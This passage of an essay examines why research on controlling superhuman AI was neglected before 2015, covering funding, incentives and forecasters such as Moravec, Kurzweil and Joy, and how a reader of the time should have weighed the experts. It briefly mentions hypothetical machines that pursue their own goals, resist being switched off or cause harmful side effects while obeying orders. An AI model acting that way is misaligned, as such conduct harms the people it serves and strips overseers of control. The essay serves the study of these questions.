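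In 2010 Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, offered his own explanation for the neglect. People had mostly discussed the singularity on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops that the Singularity Institute organised, and he thought its "highly speculative flavor" had perhaps put academics off. This can't be the whole story, because philosophers and physicists publish speculation all the time. The response to his own paper is better evidence. He restated Good's argument so that anyone who disliked the conclusion would have to choose a premise to deny:

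1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers expected AI within centuries and each later step within decades, unless a "defeater" intervened. He defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. If he had let the word cover anything that prevents AI++, his argument would have been almost true by definition.

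This gave philosophers something to work on. Anyone who agreed with Penrose that no computer can think, for example, had to answer Chalmers's reply that the argument doesn't need a computer. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system that relies on unusual physics, so engineers could in principle build a machine using the same physics. Chalmers later replied to a symposium of 26 contributions on the paper, and a university database lists 427 citations for the paper itself.

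But a clear problem was not always enough. Weld and Etzioni had stated one in 1994 and attracted only a few followers. The historian Patrick McCray has studied two other men: Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton professor who wanted to build colonies in orbit, and Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology. Times Higher Education's review of his book, *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, explains that he calls them "visioneers" because they went beyond speculation and produced disciplined design studies and some actual projects. Both men still struggled to fund their work and to shake off labels like "fringe" and "pseudoscience", according to Skeptic's announcement of a lecture by McCray. Science History Institute's *A Future without Limits* adds that chemists such as Richard Smalley rejected Drexler's approach in favour of an incremental one that used tools they already had, like the scanning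 tunnelling microscope.

A detailed plan can therefore lose out to a smaller problem that suits existing instruments. Hardly anyone offered such a plan or such a problem for machine supremacy. The visioneers were also tireless promoters, and another review, in Leonardo, concludes from McCray's research that recent science policy has relied a good deal on people like them. Moravec, however, preferred to let others defend his ideas, and none of the five promoted research on control.

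### What the authors wanted

Most of the five had little reason to promote a research programme. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) suggests why Moravec and Kurzweil in particular were so calm. Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, compared their books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. In both, weak and mortal bodies hold people back, but a transformation is coming soon in which people get new bodies and the dead return, which for Moravec and Kurzweil means as simulations. Both also treat the transformation as certain, because God has ordained it in the ancient texts and evolution makes it inevitable in the modern ones.

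Someone who is sure of a good outcome may wait for it or try to speed it up, but has no obvious reason to study what could go wrong. Moravec even expected the market to deal with badly behaved machines, because "antisocial software would sell poorly". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, traces present-day promises that technology will free the mind from the body back to Moravec and Kurzweil.

The religious parallel doesn't show that the forecasts are false, and it doesn't fit all five men. Joy read the same books, was horrified, and thought people could still prevent the outcome, yet he asked for relinquishment instead of research on control. Good did ask for work on safeguards in 1970, but nobody is known to have started the association he proposed. The forecasters' wishes explain what their books left out, but any worried reader could have supplied what was missing.

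Still, institutions did sometimes respond to what enthusiasts asked for. The NSF and the Department of Commerce sponsored conferences where, according to Geraci, many participants accepted that people would merge with machines or move their minds into them. In the volume from the 2001 conference, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge argued that enhancing human performance should be a national priority. Both worked at the NSF, where Bainbridge was a programme director whose area included AI. Geraci argues in *Apocalyptic AI* that these ideas helped lead the NSF to prioritise robotics and AI research. Kurzweil's Singularity University received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

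Geraci sometimes gives the forecasters too much credit. He writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its nanotechnology spending, but that spending was already growing fast before Kurzweil testified. Even so, people close to the AI budget were listening to such forecasts, and they took them as a case for building the machines sooner.

### Respectability

AI researchers had their own reasons for keeping quiet. In *Speed Bumps*, a chapter of his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) describes working in a field that many computer scientists thought was full of charlatans. When he interviewed at the Stanford Research Institute in 1961, a researcher there warned him that joining its neural network research could damage his reputation. In January 1981 he wrote to leading computer scientists to ask what they thought of AI. John Pierce replied that he believed he had invented the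 slogan "Artificial intelligence is real stupidity". Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the comparison between people and symbol-manipulating machines as medieval thinking.

Nilsson heard colleagues say that AI had once been criticised for its "flossiness" and should not risk its respectability now that it was making solid progress. He thought this concern had pushed them towards programs that assist human thought and away from machines with human-level intelligence. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage reproduced on the programmer Santilli's website, writes that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston shared Nilsson's view. All four belonged to the generation that had set the goal of human-level AI, so they may have mistaken a considered choice for timidity. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, for instance, rejected that goal because programs already outdid people in many areas, aeroplanes fly without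 imitating birds, and there are already plenty of humans.

Researchers had grants to protect as well as pride. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia entry, describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. The term first came up in a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the main American AI association. A researcher who remembered that debate could easily have seen a colleague's bold forecast as a threat to everyone's funding. AI was also slow to regain prestige. Communications of the ACM notes that the field went a long time without a Turing Award before Judea Pearl won in 2011 for his work on statistical reasoning.

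The timing counts against embarrassment as the main cause, because the neglect of control began before the failures. In the 1960s AI had generous funding and confident leaders, Minsky expected success within a generation, and Good had published his argument, yet nobody started research on control.

Researchers also did not give up the goal. Rodney Brooks, who once directed the laboratory Minsky had co-founded, wrote in 2018 that most people who entered AI in its first sixty years were attracted by human-level intelligence. Brooks and Nilsson could both be right, since researchers can have an ambition they leave out of their grant applications. Embarrassment probably affected what they said in public more than what they hoped to build.

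### Who paid, and for what

AI research as a whole was not short of money. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* reports that the NSF division responsible for AI grew by about 9 per cent a year for 21 years, which is roughly a sixfold increase. In 2014 it had about $185 million. In the same year two organisations did almost all the work on AI safety, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of the Singularity Institute. According to Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, they spent $1.75 million between them, less than 1 per cent of the NSF division's budget. (The comparison is rough, because the division also pays for work outside AI.)

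Public funders did sometimes pay for broad ambitions. Nilsson describes a DARPA programme of the 2000s to build a "Personalized Assistant that Learns", one of whose projects had over thirty participants from universities and companies. DARPA asked for computers that could reason, learn from experience, explain what they were doing and respond robustly to surprise. Anyone trying to control a powerful machine would want it to have most of those abilities. But DARPA wanted help with military decisions, and its managers could judge whether they were getting it. Research on controlling machines that did not exist had no such customer.

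In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, wrote that if people could create artificial intelligence at all, the first successes might lead swiftly to "artificial superintelligences" that could plan and act with overwhelming speed. He thought this would create a new economics, a new sociology and a new history. From 1987 to 1989 he directed DARPA's computing office, so he controlled a large part of the American AI budget. He used the position to cut AI research, including one of Nilsson's projects, and he is not known to have funded any work on controlling superintelligences.

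Neither lack of standing nor reluctance to mention the subject can explain why no research programme followed. Schwartz seems to have thought that superintelligence would matter enormously but that nobody had a promising way to work towards it. He thought AI's methods had run into what computer scientists call the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten choices at each step and looks twenty steps ahead must consider more than 10²⁰ possibilities, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion a second. If good rules of thumb reduce the ten choices to four, about a trillion possibilities remain, and the same computer could check them in about 18 minutes. But looking just ten steps further ahead would take more than 36 years. Schwartz expected faster progress on well-defined questions, such as whether an object of known shape can move past obstacles of known shape without hitting them.

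Popular books needed a publisher but not the approval of a review panel, and they found many readers. In Geraci's survey of robot enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one such book, mostly by Moravec or Kurzweil, though people who answer such surveys are probably keener readers than most. But a young academic needed papers and grants, and would have got neither by speculating about machine supremacy.

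Incentives are a weaker explanation for the behaviour of people who don't depend on grants. Joy, a co-founder of Sun, could have paid a few researchers himself, but he is not known to have done so.

### Standing

Building robots or computer chips does not make anyone an expert on how superhuman minds would behave or affect society. Vinge wrote science fiction, and Joy had never worked on AI. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* suggests that nobody in power cared about the Singularity because they recognised it as science fiction. Busy people do use an idea's source to decide whether to ignore it, though the source doesn't settle whether the idea is true. Publishing his 1983 column in *Omni* can't have helped Vinge's credibility, because the magazine was also a forum for the visioneers whom colleagues called fringe.

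Standing was probably not the main obstacle, though, because more eminent people got no better response. Chalmers points out that hardly anyone appreciated Good's article at the time, even though Good was an eminent academic. Minsky already had a Turing Award when he warned in 1984 about machines that put their own goals first, and Schwartz had a reputation and a budget.

Standing helps but isn't required, since people with much less of it later did better. Yudkowsky had no degree, yet an invitation to speak at his Singularity Institute's 2009 summit in New York prompted Chalmers to think further about the subject. An established academic can still bring in colleagues whom an outsider can't reach, as Chalmers did with philosophers.

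### Considered and rejected

Perhaps no research programme followed because experts considered the forecasts and decided they were wrong, which would be a legitimate reason not to start one. The best evidence for this is a special report on the singularity in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000. According to Geraci, most contributors agreed that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it, but almost all of them thought this was at least centuries away. Hanson and Vinge wrote in favour of the idea. Nilsson reports that the singularity had "provoked much derision".

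Critics also had good arguments. Chalmers, who took the singularity seriously, considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware and thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore rejected forecasts based on hardware trends. He also believed that most neuroscientists found Kurzweil's estimates for copying the brain too optimistic.

But the *Spectrum* report came out twenty years after *Mind Children*, so it can't explain the first twenty years of neglect. Geraci also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had spent most of his career. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although many of the older faculty knew Moravec and many had read his book. If any experts had examined and rejected the forecasts, one would expect to find them there. Geraci did find more interest among AI researchers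 than among roboticists. He quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who said that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops, though people can own such books without testing their arguments.

When experts did examine the forecasts, they mostly rejected the dates. But even if a machine that equals people is two hundred years away, the question of how to control it remains. The contributors' estimate of centuries also looks much too long in 2026. The AAAI panel of 2009 came closer to rejecting the danger itself, but did not explain why its members were comfortable.

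### Waiting for the machines

An engineer might reasonably argue that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. Researchers who had spent the 1990s trying to make rule-based programs obedient would have had to start again when neural networks became dominant. Even in 2012, American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* noted that computers had beaten the best human players on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but called it "not at all clear" that such clever gadgets amounted to a thinking machine.

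Safety research did grow soon afterwards. By Farquhar's estimates, spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than fifty organisations had explicit programmes. That last figure is about 3.4 per cent of the NSF division's budget for 2016, much the same share as the Human Genome Project had set aside for ethics. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which counts events in the field's history, shows almost none until 2012 or 2013 and then a burst from 2015 to 2017. (It warns that the counts reflect which events its compilers collected and not the amount of work.)

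Four things changed in those years, close enough together that it's hard to separate their effects.

| Year | Better systems | New advocates | New money | Better-posed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A neural network wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | | | |
| 2014 | | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | | |
| 2015 | | AI researchers sign an open letter on safety | Elon Musk gives $10 million for safety research | Russell, Dewey and Tegmark publish a list of research priorities |
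| 2016 | A DeepMind program beats a leading Go player | Russell opens a research centre at Berkeley | Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, makes AI safety a focus area | Researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |

Better systems came first, and Selman gave them most of the credit for changing his colleagues' minds. But they don't explain where the advocates came from, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already been writing about the danger for more than a decade, and *Superintelligence* did not depend on recent results from neural networks. Farquhar dates the field's fast growth from that book. The book also helped bring in money, since Musk publicly recommended it a few months before his donation.

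The money quickly reached people who had not worked on safety before. Musk gave his $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, which awarded about $7 million of it to 37 research teams, many of them at universities. This is strong evidence that incentives mattered, because those researchers could have taken up the question without a grant and mostly had not. Money was probably still scarce in 2016. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, a post from that year by a sympathetic outsider, gave a rough guess that safety groups could have used $10 million to $25 million well. Even the lower figure is well above what Farquhar thought they spent.

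The problems had changed less. *Timeline of AI safety* calls "Concrete Problems" a landmark. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities wrote it. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster. Weld and Etzioni had described nearly the same problem 22 years earlier, with their pothole-filling robot. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell had published methods for inferring what someone wants from how they behave, and Russell's new centre later built on that approach. Researchers could already have worked on both problems when Joy wrote his essay. By 2016 there were also programs that learned their own methods, grants for studying them, and many more people who thought the subject was serious.

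Waiting therefore made sense for only part of the work. Nobody could look inside a large language model, or test whether it deceives people, before such models existed. But researchers could have used small programs and mathematics to study side effects, human preferences and why a machine might resist being switched off. It is uncertain how useful this would have been. *A genealogy of AI safety* shows events in "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised reasoning machines, falling to a single entry by 2024, when MIRI changed direction. Work on learning human values had faded as a separate line of research by 2021, though papers on both subjects continue to appear. Some of that work was probably absorbed into research on real systems, so it may not have been wasted.

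Growth continued after capable language models arrived. By rough counts, about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom some 600 did technical research. In 2023 the British government set up a public institute to test advanced AI, something no government had done when Joy wrote. But the number of people rose by about 40 per cent a year, while spending had roughly doubled each year from 2014 to 2016. People and dollars are different measures, but the field apparently grew faster in the earlier period, when the best-known AI systems were labelling photographs and playing Go. No machine of that time could have overtaken humanity, so researchers needed only machines good enough to make the forecasts believable before they started.

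### Ranking the explanations

The seven explanations are ranked here by how much of the neglect each can account for.

| Rank | Explanation | Best evidence for it | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No workable problem | The AI clause in the 2003 nanotechnology Act, which nobody is known to have used for work on control | Weld and Etzioni's small following |
| 2 | Incentives | The university teams that joined when grants arrived in 2015 | Joy, who did not need a grant |
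| 3 | Waiting | Research that only large models made possible | Chalmers, who expected human-level AI to take more than thirty years |
| 4 | Embarrassment | Nilsson's account of his colleagues | The lack of control research in the confident 1960s |
| 5 | The authors' wishes | The response to enthusiasts at the NSF | The lack of response to Good in 1970 |
| 6 | Rejection | The *Spectrum* report of 2008 | The first twenty years, and the silence at Carnegie Mellon |
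| 7 | Standing | The dismissal of the Singularity as science fiction | Good, Minsky and Schwartz |

The top two explanations are close, but the lack of a workable problem ranks slightly above the lack of special funding. The 2003 Act offered money without a workable problem and achieved nothing, while Weld and Etzioni had a workable problem and achieved a little with ordinary grants. This comparison rests on only two cases, and the Act's clause was narrow as well as vague, which may also have limited its effect.

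Waiting comes third because better machines made the other two obstacles easier to overcome, by giving researchers something to experiment on and donors a reason to pay. A small programme could have started without better machines in the 1990s, but it would probably have stayed small.

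## Was there an expert community to defer to?

Because no research programme followed, a worried reader of Joy's essay in 2000 had nobody obvious to ask. People usually settle such worries by finding out what the experts think. AI researchers were the natural experts, but most of them said nothing about it in public. A reader could take their silence to mean either that there was nothing to worry about or that nobody had looked.

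In 2017 two writers published opposing positions on epistemic modesty, the view that one should usually defer to the relevant experts over one's own reasoning.

### The case for deferring

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a strong form of modesty, in which you give your own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally well-placed person, and much less than an expert's.

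Suppose Adam is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. They are equally good at judging trees, and each has heard all of the other's reasons. An outsider who knows only this should settle on 60 per cent, because over thousands of such trees that would work better than always siding with Adam. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, so he should say 60 per cent too. If he moves back towards 80 because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice, since they were why he said 80.

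If people's errors are independent, the average of ten guesses is off by about a third as much as a typical single guess, and the average of a hundred by about a tenth. Experts deserve extra weight because they know more. Lewis compared a layperson's opinion to a sundial, which adds nothing once you have looked at an atomic clock. His rule is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and hold no confident opinion if they don't.

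He was strict with readers who think the experts are biased or have missed something. He thought they should explain why they would do better themselves, publish their argument, and become less confident in it if the experts hear it and don't change their minds. Joy did publish, and few of the experts who replied were persuaded. But this test assumes that experts examine the arguments they hear, and even the most developed reply to Joy missed the danger that people would hand machines one decision after another.

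### What silence proves

Before 2015, hardly any academics worked on Yudkowsky's own subject, AI alignment, which is the study of how to design AI systems whose goals stay safe as the systems become more capable. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) asked whether he should have concluded that no useful work was within reach, since academics would otherwise have been doing it already.

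Yudkowsky's method was to ask who would gain by correcting a mistake. A $20 bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down, because otherwise one of the thousands of people walking past would have taken it. Mispriced shares are similarly hard to find, because anyone who spots one can profit by trading on the error, which corrects the price. But Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and could go on doing so. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could profit by correcting its policy.

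AI researchers in the 1990s were in much the same position as the governors. Neither their grants nor their promotions depended on knowing how to control a superhuman machine. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that no useful work was possible. It isn't evidence that the work was needed either, because funders also, rightly, don't pay researchers to prepare for imaginary dangers.

The Bank of Japan example also supports Yudkowsky's case less than it seems to. He read economists who disagreed with the bank, noticed that some of them had been right before, and found their reasoning sound as far as he could follow it. He was choosing between experts rather than working out monetary policy alone.

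Yudkowsky knew that his method was easy to abuse. In *Living in an inadequate world*, a later chapter, he warned that sloppy readers would see broken institutions everywhere and end up questioning what physicists could really know about the Higgs boson. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's conclusion, he rejected both modesty and immodesty as rules of thumb because people who follow either tend to overcorrect. He also mentions in *Hero Licensing* (2017) that he co-founded MIRI and came up with several of the early research problems in alignment, so he had good reason to want the academics to have been wrong.

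Lewis accepted that expertise has gaps. Public health experts, for example, know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine. He thought his own subject, global biological catastrophes, was too little studied to have settled methods. He advised people working in these gaps to consult experts in neighbouring fields and to imagine what a crowd of equally reasonable people would conclude. But he thought such gaps were rare. The two men therefore disagree mostly about how often expertise is missing, and both could have agreed that it was missing for machine supremacy in 2000.

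Lewis also thought that people who are good at spotting when experts are wrong are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not, like venture capitalists whose investments mostly fail. A reader could have put Joy in this class, thought him probably wrong, and still wanted somebody to investigate.

### Goldman's tests

A reader who decides to rely on experts still has to choose which ones. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when supposed experts disagree:

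- the arguments they give
- the agreement of other experts
- their credentials, or other experts' opinions of them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Laypeople can rarely check an expert's premises, but they can notice when one side in a debate keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. Goldman took answering objections as a sign of greater expertise, though he warned that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. Kurzweil did best on this test because he answered his critics at length and in detail. Vinge did worse, since he retreated to a much milder claim in the 1998 email discussion, and Moravec cheerfully left others to defend his ideas. These differences probably reflect the men's temperaments more than who was right.

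Goldman treated credentials as a kind of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered their methods. Minsky's Turing Award and Moravec's post at Carnegie Mellon were good credentials in AI and robotics. But nobody awarded credentials in predicting what machines would do to society. Joy acknowledged this when he wrote that he entered the debate "as a generalist". He had helped to design three microprocessor architectures, so he was very well placed to judge whether chips would keep improving. But that experience gave him no special knowledge of whether a fast computer would think, or of how governments and companies would behave once one did.

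On interests, Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Moravec ran a robotics laboratory, Kurzweil sold technology and books about its future, and Vinge wrote novels on the subject. Minsky and Kurzweil also hoped for the longer lives they were predicting. Joy is more credible on this count because he was warning the public about his own industry, though the warning also made him much better known.

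The researchers who stayed silent had interests too, since talk of machines taking over could have lost them grants and respect. Goldman thought outsiders have particular trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts they might consult also have it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, laypeople can verify the astronomer's expertise without sharing it.

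The five had hardly any record of this kind in 2000. Minsky's 1967 forecast of success within a generation had failed or was about to, and the period Vinge had forecast had not yet begun. Joy trusted Kurzweil partly because of his "proven ability to imagine and create the future", but Kurzweil's record was one of inventions. Building a reading machine shows that someone can judge what technology will allow in a few years, which is much easier than judging what it will allow in thirty.

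People who doubted the dates had a better record, since the forecasts of human-level AI that had come due by then had all been too early. But such sceptics are right every year until human-level AI arrives. Vinge wrote in 1993 that critics of machine intelligence would have "good press" for a while, until hardware caught up with the brain. That was a sensible prediction, but it also gave his supporters a reason to ignore the critics, and Lewis pointed out that most cranks have a story about why the mainstream doesn't recognise them.

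### How many witnesses?

Goldman showed that counting the experts who agree can mislead. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, a layperson who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers. This caution applies to the five, even though agreement with other experts looks like the test on which they should do best, because all five were respected and had reached a similar conclusion.

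The effect is easy to see with some invented numbers. Suppose a reader gives a 10 per cent chance to the claim that machines will overtake people within a century, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a witness is twice as likely to make this forecast if it is true as if it is false. Hearing one witness doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. Five witnesses who reached their views separately double the odds five times:

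1/9 × 2⁵ = 32/9, which is a probability of 78 per cent.

If the other four only repeat the first, they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Each one's agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 18 per cent.

Most real cases fall between these two. Suppose each of the other four does a little checking, and is therefore 1.2 times as likely to agree with the first witness when he is right as when he is wrong. The calculation is then

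1/9 × 2 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 4.1/9, which is a probability of 32 per cent.

Two separate witnesses would have produced 31 per cent, so these five linked ones are worth about two.

The five technologists were linked by influence and collaboration. Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec and listed Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* among his sources. Moravec had already acknowledged Vinge's influence. Minsky borrowed the phrase "mind children" from Moravec, wrote the epilogue to Vinge's novel and contributed to Kurzweil's first book. Joy heard the argument from Kurzweil and then found support for it in Moravec's writing.

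Goldman said such people can still be partly independent if they have evidence of their own, or if they listen to someone else's reasons, look hard for flaws and find none. Joy did some of this checking for hardware, since he knew Moore's law from his own work and had long doubted that it would last. For the later steps of the argument he mostly took Kurzweil and Moravec at their word.

It therefore makes sense to count the witnesses separately for each step.

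| Step | Had his own evidence or experience | Relied on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will keep improving | Moravec, Kurzweil, partly Joy | Vinge |
| A computer can match the brain's computing power within decades | Moravec, Kurzweil | Vinge, Joy |
| Engineers can turn that power into a mind | Minsky, Moravec, Kurzweil | Joy |
| Such a mind will quickly design better ones | Nobody | |
| People will lose control, merge with the machines or disappear | Nobody | |

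Vinge is missing from the third row because he had believed in superhuman minds since before *Mind Children* came out, but had no experience of building AI. For the last two steps, the five offered reasoning and analogies, which a reader could judge without asking how many experts agreed. They also contradicted one another about what would happen to people, so there was no consensus on that question to defer to.

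Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about linked opinions is not true in general, and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add evidence in at least one way, by choosing well whom to follow. If Joy was good at telling sound forecasters from unsound ones, then his being convinced by Kurzweil counts slightly in Kurzweil's favour. But Joy seems to have chosen Kurzweil for his inventions, so it probably counts for very little.

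Deference can also make a whole group slower to reach the right answer. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight. People announce their guesses in turn, each combining the average so far with what they see for themselves. The more they defer to the average, the more slowly it approaches the true weight. Lewis recognised the problem and advised people to report both what they would think on their own and what they conclude after hearing others. A reader of Joy's essay could partly work out what he would have thought on his own, because Joy was open about where he got his ideas.

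### The reply that Joy heard

Near the end of his essay, Joy complained that many people who knew about the dangers seemed "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they told him that this was nothing new and that experts had already written about it. "There are universities filled with bioethicists who study this stuff all day long," they said. Joy did not name these people or the experts they had in mind. He replied that he knew how much authorities had written and lectured on the subject, but he doubted that it had reached the public, and he argued that knowing about a danger is no excuse for not acting.

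He could have answered better by asking whether the bioethicists studied robots. The reply was true of genetics, where bioethics was an established profession with a budget. It was partly true of nanotechnology, where Eric Drexler and the Foresight Institute had written about the dangers.

For AI, it is hard to find anyone who fits. John Searle and Roger Penrose had written at length about whether a computer could think or be conscious, but not about what people should do if one became more capable than humans. The philosopher John Leslie had written a book on human extinction in general. Computer ethics was a recognised subject by then, but it mostly dealt with matters such as privacy, software ownership and responsibility for errors. Good, Minsky, and Weld and Etzioni had each written something directly relevant and then worked mainly on other problems. Bioethicists as a profession do not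 seem to have studied the control of intelligent machines.

Robotics was only one of Joy's three subjects, so the people he spoke to may have answered most of his worries fairly. But anyone who applied their reply to AI would have deferred to experts on a different subject.

Lewis illustrates how much this choice can matter by imagining someone in the early 1940s asking whether anyone would soon build explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He suggests checking whether the two groups had talked and which one had changed its mind, or whether some third party had heard both and acted, as the American and German governments had on the physicists' view. A reader in 2000 who tried this for machine supremacy would have found that the groups had barely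 talked. The Stanford symposium that April was one of the few occasions when they did. Nobody there is on record as changing sides, and no government had acted.

Deferring to the people who had thought about machine supremacy the longest was also a problem, because they had usually expected it from the start. Lewis observes a similar pattern in the philosophy of religion, where most specialists believe in God although most other philosophers don't, and suspects that belief leads people to take up the subject. The AI researchers who ignored the question of machine supremacy did not have this bias, but they had not studied the question either.

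### Three readings of the silence

A careful reader in 2000 could have explained the experts' silence in three ways.

**No expert community had taken responsibility for the question.** On this reading, the experts' silence would be almost no evidence for or against the forecasts. Readers would have had to judge the arguments themselves, knowing how often amateurs get such things wrong, and could not have justified a probability close to zero or one. This reading did not support Joy's remedy, because a question nobody has studied is a poor basis for banning whole fields of research, but it did support paying people to study the question.

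**Experts had judged the question premature.** John Holland and John Koza argued much the same at Stanford, and both expected machine minds to take longer than Kurzweil and Moravec did. If most AI researchers agreed with them, readers should have deferred to them about timing and discounted the nearer dates. But believing that the machines are far off is no reason to think they will be safe when they come. Readers in 2000 also had no recent survey of AI researchers to consult, and the profession's own panel did not express its scepticism until 2009, so they would have had to guess at a consensus from a handful of talks and book reviews.

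**There were individual experts but no institution.** Minsky had warned in 1984 that programs could misinterpret their goals, and Weld and Etzioni had shown in 1994 how a program can cause harm while carrying out an order. The reader could have accepted from them that keeping an obedient machine harmless was a real technical problem with only partial solutions. But it was nobody's job to connect such results with the forecasts, for example by working out whether a machine that designs its own successor would pass on the constraints its makers gave it, so the reader had no considered verdict on machine supremacy to defer to.

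The last of these explanations best fits the evidence on the technical problem of control. The larger question of what would happen to people is better described as "orphaned". Given the dates, experts could plausibly have judged the question premature, but that doesn't match the reply Joy heard, that experts were already studying the dangers.

So in 2000 a reader who practised Lewis's kind of modesty and one who followed Yudkowsky could have reached much the same position. Neither had grounds to believe that machines would overtake people by 2030, or to be sure that they wouldn't. Both could have supported one of Joy's more modest efforts, which was to get the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up the dangers he had twice raised at events sponsored by the Aspen Institute. A committee there could not have predicted when the machines would arrive, but readers could have consulted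 it.
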